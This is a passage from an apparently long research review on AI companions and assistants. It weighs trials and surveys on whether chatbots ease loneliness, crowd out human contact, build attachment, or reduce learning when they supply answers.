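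Lonelier people showed a similar split between wanting and liking. Participants who began with worse social health found the AI less engaging than others did, but wanted more AI companionship in future. People who already used AI heavily reported more sadness at parting from the AI and a much stronger wish for future companionship. But the researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular groups reacted more strongly when the AI combined warmth with personal conversation, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The people who seem most vulnerable may respond more strongly to any AI, including a cold one.

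### Is sadness at parting a sign of dependence?

The trial's case that "wanting" grows relies heavily on one statement about sadness. People can be sad when a holiday or a good television series ends, even if they don't depend on it. In the review Dolan describes, distress at separation is only one of the four marks of attachment.

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), another study that followed users over time, other researchers asked more searching questions. They asked whether people spent longer with their companion than they intended, thought about how to free up more time for it, or could imagine becoming restless or irritable without it. The answers would distinguish a person who will miss the AI from one who is struggling to control their use.

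Besides sadness, Kirk's team measured things such as whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions. Warm models added 2.7 points to a score that combined this wish with acting on the AI's advice. But the signs of growing attachment are strongest for sadness, while the feeling of being understood declined. The trial gives better evidence that people come to miss a warm AI than that they come to depend on it.

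### How the results fit the three-part test

Applying the three-part test (early gain, later loss and feedback) requires knowing how people would have done without the product. Kirk's trial can't show that, because everyone in it talked to an AI. Zhao and colleagues came closer with their deactivation experiment. Kirk's trial compared a warm AI with a cold one, which is more relevant to whether a company could have designed its product better.

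On that narrower comparison, people gained early from the warm models, enjoying them more and feeling better after talking to them. The trial found no later loss. The lead in enjoyment shrank but didn't reverse, and mental health was no worse with warm models than with cold ones. But four weeks is a short time to look for such a loss. People in treatment for machine gambling had typically taken about a year to develop a disorder, and the trial's participants spent less than an hour a week with the AI.

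The setting may have affected the results in other ways. Participants had to talk to the AI nearly every day, which could have bored people who would otherwise have taken a break. Real users can leave when they lose interest. The model was also much weaker than the leading ones even in 2025, and a model that is better at conversation might keep its appeal for longer.

The evidence for feedback is the weakest, although it has attracted the boldest claims. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, said the trial showed that relationships with AI lead to self-reinforcing loops of attachment and distress. A summary of the talk calls the pattern "addiction-like". The paper on the trial says only that warm models "may create" such cycles. Its evidence is that people who were sadder at parting were also keener on AI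 companionship in future. But someone who was fond of chatbots from the start would probably score high on both, even if neither feeling caused the other.

The trial couldn't have directly observed a loop between attachment and use, because the researchers fixed how often participants talked to the AI. To find out whether attachment leads to more use, researchers would have to let people choose how much time they spend with the AI, and check whether those given a warm model gradually spend more even as they enjoy it less.

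## Does the relief an AI companion gives from loneliness last?

People usually feel less lonely just after talking to an AI companion, but most of the relief seems to be gone by the next day. Over two or three weeks, companions have reduced loneliness no more than word games or a one-sentence diary. Some chatbots built for mental health have done better, but mostly against weaker comparisons. Unlike the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of these experiments included people who didn't talk to an AI.

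### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to Jessie, a chatty AI companion that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Others talked to another participant, watched YouTube or sat alone doing nothing. A fifth group talked to Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person, and the analysis included only those who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

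| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 SD lower |
| Talking to a stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 SD lower |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 SD lower |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 SD lower (could be chance) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 SD higher |

The chatbot did about as well as a stranger, but the groups had only 32 to 58 people each. A simple comparison of two groups of 50 can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.56 standard deviations, so the chatbot could have been a good deal better or worse than the stranger. The researchers also excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for giving a wrong answer about what the survey had asked them, but the results were similar with those people included.

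Larger experiments support the finding. In one, 1,381 people talked to the companion Jessie, to an assistant that avoided emotional replies, or to a limited bot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three ran on GPT-4. Talking to Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, talking to the assistant lowered it by 2.1, and talking to the limited bot didn't lower it at all. In another experiment, 713 people rated their loneliness only after the conversation, and those who had talked to Jessie scored 0.40 SD lower than those who had talked to the limited bot. The relief therefore doesn't depend on asking people about loneliness first.

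De Freitas and colleagues think the companion works mainly by making people feel heard. Participants rated Jessie 71 out of 100 on this and the assistant 25. But they rated how heard and how lonely they felt at the same time, so a good mood could have improved both ratings. The published version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that distraction and the chance to talk about oneself don't fully explain the relief.

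### A week of daily conversations

The same researchers then had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This time Jessie had access to earlier conversations. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The analysis covers the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who took part every day. On average, a conversation lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7, or by 0.20 SD. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that.

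The relief didn't carry over from one day to the next. By a rough calculation from the trends in the paper, users' loneliness before each conversation fell by about 1.35 points a day. It fell by 1.42 points a day in the control group, which used no chatbot. De Freitas (2026) writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

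Loneliness in the control group fell by about 8.5 points between the first day and the last, a larger drop than a single conversation with Jessie produced. The daily check-ins may have felt caring, as the researchers suggest, or people may have answered more casually as the week went on. Either way, chatbot users in a trial with no control group may well report less loneliness over time even if the chatbot does nothing.

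Someone who feels better for a few hours every day has gained something, even if they wake up just as lonely each morning. The study didn't measure loneliness again later in the day, so the relief could have lasted ten minutes or all evening.

### Two weeks with a chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) compares a chatbot with human company over a longer period. It studied 296 students in their first term at the University of British Columbia, many of whom had just left their old friends behind. Each student had one of three daily tasks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot named Sam that was designed as an ideal supportive friend, or writing one sentence about their day (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*).

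Loneliness fell by about 9% over two weeks among students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among students who texted a chatbot named Sam and among those who wrote in a diary.

The chatbot, Sam, improved students' mood for a while. They reported less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the diary, but only the students with a human partner reported more positive mood. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that the chatbot was like a "digital painkiller", which removes the symptom for a time but doesn't treat the cause.

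After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the student pairs carried on, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the diary writers. About a third of the pairs also swapped contact details.

Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' did, so lack of warmth can't explain its poor result. Li points out that students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and suspects that people feel less lonely partly through caring for someone else. The trial can't separate this explanation from a more practical one, which is that a fellow student can invite you to a party.

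De Freitas raises two objections to the trial. The student pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, which may have given them a head start, and it was unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li says in the interview that Sam did have a memory, so only the first objection remains.

Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. That left less room for improvement, though a human partner still helped. The size of the trial is a bigger limitation. With about 100 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm from Sam.

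### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to text with Replika or play online word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score based on people's satisfaction with their friendships, family ties and place in the community. This trial was smaller still, and could have missed a difference of less than about 0.45 standard deviations.

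Guingrich and Graziano found some evidence against the common worry that AI companions, by easing loneliness, weaken the urge to see people. After one week, Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point measure of wanting company, support or someone to talk to, compared with 1.46 for people who played word games. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the third. But the researchers didn't ask whose company people wanted. The chatbot may have encouraged some users to seek out friends, left them unsatisfied, or made them want more of the chatbot.

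Users' opinions of Replika were a poor guide to its effects. People who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their social lives, with a correlation of 0.71 by the end of the study, but they showed no detectable difference in social health. They may have noticed a benefit the questionnaire missed, or credited a chatbot they liked with improvements that never happened.

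In a survey four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of the word-game players who responded said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users said they had kept using the app. Only six of the 65 Replika users were still using it by then. This suggests that the average person doesn't quickly get hooked on a companion. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, since researchers paid these participants to use Replika.

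### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. People typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one. In each of these three groups, they discussed personal matters, impersonal matters such as how history shaped technology, or whatever they liked.

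The assigned conditions made very little difference to loneliness. Participants assigned to either of the two voices were slightly less lonely than those assigned to text, and those assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones. The estimated differences were only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

Even these small differences depend on an adjustment for how long people spent talking or typing, which undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. So when the adjustment matches people at six minutes a day, it compares typists who were keener than most in their group with typical users of the expressive voice.

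The trial is better known for its findings on heavy use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But they chose how long to talk, so, as with a survey, these results can't show that heavy use caused the harm. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for events during the month, such as a break-up, that could have made someone both lonelier and keener to talk. To test whether the time itself does harm, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of it, such as five minutes or an hour a day.

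The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, which also limits what the trial can show about the average user. Participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. De Freitas's control group shows that just taking part in a study can also lower reported loneliness.

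In a smaller study described by Guingrich and Graziano, Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about their feelings and relationships every day for five weeks, while a comparison group of 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to their chatbot but not more dependent on it, and reported enjoying other people's company more as the weeks went on.

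### Chatbots built for mental health

The benefits of an app that teaches people to handle their problems might outlast the conversation. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which a wellness chatbot reduced college students' loneliness. Students with the app also felt more connected to their university than those without it. This is stronger evidence of lasting relief than any of the companion trials offer. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which appears to report the same trial, found no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The paper suggests this was because the students were mostly well at the start and the app was designed to prevent problems, not treat them.

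However, the students without the app got nothing in its place, so those with it may have improved because they expected to, or because they had a daily routine and felt that someone was taking an interest. Li's diary writers also had a routine and daily surveys, and Sam did no better than the diary. The wellness app might have done better than a diary, but its trial didn't compare the two.

Another trial suggests that the help from even a single conversation can last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot that encourages people to rethink their beliefs about a break-up, against a control group that only answered surveys. It measured distress after a week and again after a month, and reports a sustained reduction. Jessie's effect, by contrast, was gone by the next day. One possible reason is that people keep a new way of looking at a break-up after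 the chat ends, but lose the company. Distress over an ex-partner isn't the same as loneliness, though, and the one-month check was a later addition that the researchers treated as exploratory.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found that users of Ash, another chatbot for mental health, reported more satisfying relationships and more active daily lives over the study period, but it had no control group. The researchers see the results as evidence against the fear that such chatbots isolate people, though they say controlled trials need to confirm this. People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved without the chatbot. Some users also dropped out, perhaps because they felt better or much worse.

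*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, rates the evidence that structured therapy chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term as stronger than the evidence that companions relieve loneliness. Researchers have run more randomised trials of therapy chatbots, which also have a narrower aim.

### Why do the results differ?

Part of the answer is that the trials measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt just after a conversation. Guingrich and Graziano asked how often statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" applied to them. A companion could therefore make someone feel less lonely after every chat without changing their social life.

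The two studies also compared the chatbot with different kinds of strangers. In the 15-minute experiment, the stranger was an anonymous person online whom the participant would probably never meet again. In Li's trial, the stranger was a student on the same campus, and the pair had two weeks to become friends. The chatbot did about as well as the anonymous stranger, but not as well as the fellow student. It may offer roughly what a conversation with a stranger offers, without the chance of making a friend.

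People who are very lonely may benefit more than the participants in most of these trials. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that in the De Freitas experiments, people who were lonelier beforehand did get relief. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness* describes a trial with 120 severely lonely college students, which found that Replika eased their loneliness. The students followed a detailed plan that included regularly describing their emotions and completing psychological assessments, so the plan may have helped as much as Replika's companionship.

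Older people who live alone also have more to gain, but there is little evidence on them. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* cites a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker became less lonely over two months. The frequent users may have been healthier or more sociable from the start. In a 12-week study of 50 older people with chronic pain, loneliness fell among those who followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant, but the comparison group also used a voice assistant.

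*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants in total. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 SD, a large effect if real. But the plausible range runs from a fall of 2.57 SD to a rise of 1.23 SD, so the pooled result provides almost no evidence about whether these products help.

All the companion trials also involved light use. The average participant in the Fang trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over four weeks, and the Replika users spent more than three hours over three weeks. Nobody has randomly assigned people to use a companion as heavily as Ayrin used her ChatGPT boyfriend. The evidence on use over a year or more comes from surveys.

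## Does long-term AI use crowd out other people?

Long-term AI use probably does crowd out other people, to a small extent. When researchers paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, the users saw more of other people and felt slightly less lonely. Surveys that follow chatbot users for a year suggest the same effect. But they also show that lonely people turn to chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much of the link between chatbot use and loneliness is caused by the chatbots.

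AI could displace contact with other people in two ways. Chatting with an AI companion takes time that could be spent with friends. An assistant can also remove a reason to talk to someone, even if using it takes hardly any time. If displacement explains the loneliness, people should see less of others as their AI use grows, and more of them when they stop using it.

### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

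*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), participants answered up to four surveys, four months apart. In each survey, they reported how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for company, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at any given time.

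Repeated surveys let researchers check which comes first. Write L for loneliness and U for chatbot use, with 1 for an earlier survey and 2 for the next one. In its simplest form, the method fits two equations:

L₂ = a·L₁ + b·U₁

U₂ = c·U₁ + d·L₁

Suppose two people are equally lonely in January, but one of them uses chatbots more. If b is above zero, the heavier user will tend to be lonelier in May. Because they started out equally lonely, January's loneliness can't explain the difference. In the second equation, if d is above zero, the lonelier of two people who use chatbots equally in January will tend to use them more in May.

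Stricter analyses compare each person's loneliness and chatbot use with that person's usual levels. This keeps lasting differences between people from being mistaken for effects of the chatbot. A shy man, for example, may be both lonelier and keener on chatbots than average all year round.

The answer depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
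|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No |

So the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is more consistent than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. One possible reason for the split is that a single question measures loneliness only roughly. If it doesn't fully capture how lonely people were in January, the heavier users may have been lonelier than their answers showed, and they would still be lonelier in May even if the chatbot had no effect. A broader measure would have less of this problem. But Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, and a real effect is harder to detect on a measure that barely changes in four months.

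The surveys also covered major events such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent, so the analysis could take them into account. But another change, such as losing a job, could have led people first to a chatbot and later to loneliness. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

If both directions are real, loneliness leads to chatbot use, which leads to more loneliness, and the harm can compound. But this loop could be very weak. Suppose that feeling one SD more isolated raised chatbot use by 0.1 SD after four months, and each SD of use raised isolation by 0.1 SD after another four. The loop would then add only 0.01 SD to the original isolation in eight months. Hedrih reports that average social use of chatbots didn't change significantly over the year, which suggests that the loop didn't escalate quickly for most users, though it might have for a few.

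### Character.AI users, a year apart

Character.AI users are a better group for studying companionship, since many treat its characters as friends. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users once for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

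People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others who used it just as intensively. The gap was wider among the most intensive users and those most willing to confide in it. But confiding in the app may have been a sign of problems they already had. In the chats that some users shared with the researchers, 61% of the most personal conversations concerned emotional distress and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts.

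People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship. If the app made up for missing friends, using it for companionship should have been associated with better well-being for these people than for those with many friends. The survey found no such difference. Yutong Zhang, the survey's lead researcher, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) that AI companionship is a "social snack" that eases loneliness briefly but doesn't provide what people need in the long run.

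Other surveys have found different results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, although problematic use and social network size did. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher well-being, especially if they were lonely. One-off surveys can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show how users were doing before they started using AI companions.

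*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on two surveys of Character.AI users, taken about a year apart. The first had 1,182 respondents, of whom 439 returned for the second. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using the app. Intensive users tended to remain intensive. They were also more likely a year later to be using chatbots for companionship and confiding in them, even after the analysis adjusted for how much they had done so at the start.

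At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. To estimate how much lower contact might contribute to lower well-being, the researchers multiplied the two links:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This indirect effect means that a person whose use was one SD above average would have well-being about 0.02 SD lower through reduced contact, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The figure was the same for companionship use and for confiding in chatbots. A separate analysis of the link from initial use through continued use to well-being a year later gave indirect effects of −0.02 to −0.03.

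Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact with people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. But in their estimates for intensity of use, reduced contact accounts for only about a quarter of the link (−0.02, compared with −0.06 for the rest). The larger part was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), though that doesn't mean it was zero.

The timing of the measurements is a more serious problem. The study recorded contact with people only at the follow-up, with one question about the past week, so it can't show that anyone's contact had fallen. A user who saw two people a week before downloading the app, and still sees two, would count as evidence of displacement. The link between use and contact also relies on chatbot use at the follow-up, when people also reported their well-being. A bad month might by itself lead someone to see fewer friends, chat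 more with a bot and feel worse.

Chatbot use at the start of the study, the only measure of use that clearly came first, had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The researchers also simulated how much people might have used chatbots between the two surveys. Simulated use was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. This could mean that recent use matters most, or that people use chatbots more when they already feel low.

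About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them (about 700 of the 743 missing people). However, those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used the app less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for these differences, but they couldn't correct for what happened to people during the year. For example, the follow-up data would not include someone who made new friends and stopped filling in online surveys.

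The two Character.AI studies also differ on intensive use. In the first, people who used the app more intensively had higher well-being overall, but in the second, which adjusted for earlier well-being, they had lower well-being. The measure of intensity may partly explain the difference, because it counts pride in using chatbots as well as hours of use, so happy enthusiasts could score highly.

### Replika users on Reddit

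Old social media posts can show how people were doing before anyone studied them. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared 1,984 of these users with three other groups on Reddit: those who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, those who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and those who posted about films or cute animals.

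To make the groups similar, the researchers matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress their earlier posts had shown. They then compared how each group changed, as the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges did. They used software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicide to check each post for signs of distress.

Signs of loneliness and suicidal thinking increased more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups. The additional increase was roughly 4 to 6 posts per thousand for loneliness and 6 to 14 for suicidal thinking. Signs of depression and stress also rose more. Replika users also wrote more about relationships, which the researchers interpret as a possible benefit.

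The starting date is each person's first post about Replika, not their first use of it. Some people may have used the app happily for months and gone to the forum only when something went wrong. Others may have tried it because they were becoming lonelier, and their loneliness might have increased anyway. By definition, people began posting in a Replika forum only on their starting date. The forum gave them a place to discuss loneliness with sympathetic strangers, so the share of lonely posts could also have risen even if their feelings had stayed the same.

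In February 2023 Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play, and many users were distraught. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared forum posts before and after the change and linked it to mourning and worse mental health. The Reddit study selected people who had posted between January 2023 and February 2025, so the change may also account for some of the distress it found. That distress would still be a harm from depending on a companion, but not one caused by seeing less of other people.

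The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, some of whom described AI displacing people in their lives. One said that Replika was "enough" and that they no longer saw the need for friends. This person had tried to put human relationships first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. Another user, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, tried to help the friendship by rehearsing what to say with a chatbot character that resembled her.

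Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that an undemanding companion "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". This would be another form of displacement, in which a person has time to see friends but finds it too much effort. The interviews show that this can happen, but not how often. The university describes the work as one of the first "causal" long-term studies of AI companions, but according to the paper, it can't establish true causality.

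### Two weeks without an AI assistant

The short chatbot trials by Guingrich and Graziano and by Fang and colleagues assigned people at random, which avoids the question of whether AI use or reduced contact with other people came first. Neither trial found a clear effect on people's social lives.

Zhao and colleagues did find an effect on users' social lives in a deactivation experiment they ran between May and July 2026. The 625 participants, all ChatGPT users, gave up AI for either one day or fourteen. Getting things done was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in participants' conversations. Any social effect would therefore have to come mainly from ordinary uses such as looking things up or getting advice.

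| Outcome | Two weeks without AI, compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower |
| How often people saw others in person | 0.18 SD higher |
| Feeling of having people to rely on | 0.10 SD higher |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 SD higher (could be chance) |
| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 SD higher (could be chance) |
| Time spent working each day | No clear change |
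| Mood and general well-being | No clear change |

In daily reports, people who had given up AI also interacted with more people than the control group did. The differences in the number of people and the time spent with them both grew over the two weeks, which fits a gradual change in habits better than an early burst of enthusiasm.

The drop in loneliness may have been too small to affect general well-being. Giving up AI may also have had drawbacks, such as more tedious work, that cancelled out the social benefit. In the social media experiments, by contrast, people who left Facebook reported feeling slightly better overall.

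### What people did instead

The researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a change that was mixed or for the worse. Some people gave reasons or examples:

- 18.8% had sought out more contact, for example by staying longer in conversations
- 9.2% had more free time or fewer distractions
- 8.5% felt more present or genuine with other people
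- 7.7% had asked people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI

The last group shows most clearly that AI use replaced everyday requests to other people, and that group is small. Some people may have started asking others for help without thinking to mention it. But most of the extra contact may have come from people spending less time on a screen or deciding to make an effort.

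Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changes in people's social lives after one week accounted for lower loneliness at the end. More time with others accounted for a reduction of about 0.03 SD, and greater satisfaction with that time for about 0.05 SD. These results fit displacement, but they are less secure than the main finding because the researchers randomly assigned who gave up AI but not how much people socialized. Someone who became more cheerful in the first week might have gone out more and also felt less lonely later.

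### Longer use mattered more than heavier use

When people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer. The amount of time they had spent on AI each day made no difference to the size of the drop. One would expect this if the harm builds up slowly, as people get out of the habit of asking others. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may have stopped consulting colleagues altogether, even if they use it for only twenty minutes a day.

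However, people were not randomly assigned to open their accounts early, so early adopters may differ from later ones in age, job or temperament, any of which could affect how they respond to giving up AI. The lack of a link with daily use also counts against the simplest version of displacement, in which every hour with AI is an hour taken from other people. But people often estimate their own daily use poorly, which could hide a real link.

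### Could the participants' expectations explain the result?

The one-day control group probably did not remove the effect of participants' expectations. People in the two-week group may also have made a special effort to see others because they were in an experiment. That extra contact would be real, but it would not show what AI had been displacing.

The follow-up offers a partial check on participants' reports. Two weeks after the experiment ended, people in the two-week group reported AI use 0.43 SD lower than the control group's. But ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference, with estimated gaps of about 0.04 SD for messages and 0.11 SD for time. The records covered only ChatGPT and only some of the participants, so both results could be right. But people may also have overstated how much they had changed, and they could have done the same when they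 reported on their social lives.

Some people in the two-week group also broke the rules by using AI. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% avoided it for the full two weeks. The main analysis still counted rule-breakers in their assigned group, which keeps the comparison fair but probably understates the effect of a complete break.

OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis. It also has no obvious reason to want a finding that people are less lonely without ChatGPT.

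### Did the benefit last?

At the follow-up, when participants were free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD. The increase from 0.10 SD during the experiment could easily be chance, since the reported p-value of 0.016 implies a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.30 SD for the later figure. The earlier figure also averages several surveys taken during the two weeks, while the later one comes from a single survey.

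A lasting benefit is hard to explain if the ChatGPT records are right and people soon went back to their old habits. They may have kept up friendships they had revived during the break. They also had reason to believe that two weeks without AI had done them good, and that belief could have lasted.

Dropout is another possible explanation, and it had grown since the final survey. By the follow-up, 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the control group were missing. By the same rough calculation as before, dropout could explain the whole difference only if the missing controls were about 0.5 SD less lonely than those who remained.

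The experiment may be a poor guide to the effects of giving up an AI companion. People who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe usually know someone who can cook, but those who give up an AI partner may have no one to ring and could spend the evening alone. The effect could also be larger, because companions compete more directly with friends, and heavy users would get back hours in which they wanted company.

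## Do people learn less when an AI assistant helps them?

People often learn less when an AI assistant gives them answers. When it explains things instead, they may learn as much as they would alone, or more. Most of the experiments run for between ten minutes and a week. They test people without the tool, because work done with AI doesn't show how much of it the person could have done alone.

### Why effort builds skill

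Recalling something strengthens the memory more than seeing it again does. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students spend four short periods studying a passage. Others studied it for one period and spent the other three writing down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had only studied recalled more of the passage than the others (83% versus 71%), but after a week they recalled less (40% versus 61%).

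Struggling with a problem can also help people learn. In 2014 the learning researcher Manu Kapur reported that students who attempted a new kind of maths problem before the lesson on it understood the underlying idea better than students who had the lesson first. A failed attempt shows learners what they don't understand, so they know what to listen for in the lesson.

A student who is given the answer doesn't have to recall the material, try and fail, or correct their mistakes. They still finish the task, so the missing practice is easy to overlook. But a student who is completely stuck isn't learning much either, and a good explanation can help them continue. An AI assistant can give an answer or an explanation, depending on its design and what the student asks for.

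### Better practice, worse tests

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two kinds of AI help among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Over one autumn, the pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions that covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

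The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a guided tutor that ran on the same model, GPT-4. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints instead of solutions.

| How pupils practised | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
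|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had only their books, a gap of 5.4 points out of 100 (0.19 SD), with a plausible range of about 1 to 10 points. The tutor group did about as well on the exam as the pupils with books, despite its much higher practice scores.

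Pupils with the chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought it had raised their exam scores.

Pupils' most common message to the chatbot simply asked for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they used it as a "crutch". The chatbot's mistakes seem less likely to explain the result. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems, but pupils did not do significantly worse on exam problems when it tended to use faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem. Later models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would raise practice scores further without making pupils do any more of the work.

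The Anthropic coding trial described earlier found a similar loss among adults, with quiz averages of 50% for programmers who had AI and 67% for those who didn't. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave both groups up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. The AI assistant could write the full solution. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter less, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

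The programmers who used AI gained little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and some spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with it, so the AI group had less practice fixing errors.

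Unlike the Turkish pupils, programmers who used AI rated their own learning lower than those who worked without it. Some said they had been lazy or wished they had concentrated more. They had little reason to concentrate at the time, because they were paid a flat fee and had been told to work as fast as they could. Many employees are under similar pressure.

Students who do better on homework with AI don't always do worse on exams without it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which randomly chosen students got access to two AI tools earlier than the rest. These students earned higher homework marks, but their scores on the next exam, which they took without AI, were not significantly different from those of the other students. Teachers who saw only the homework would have overestimated what these students could do alone.

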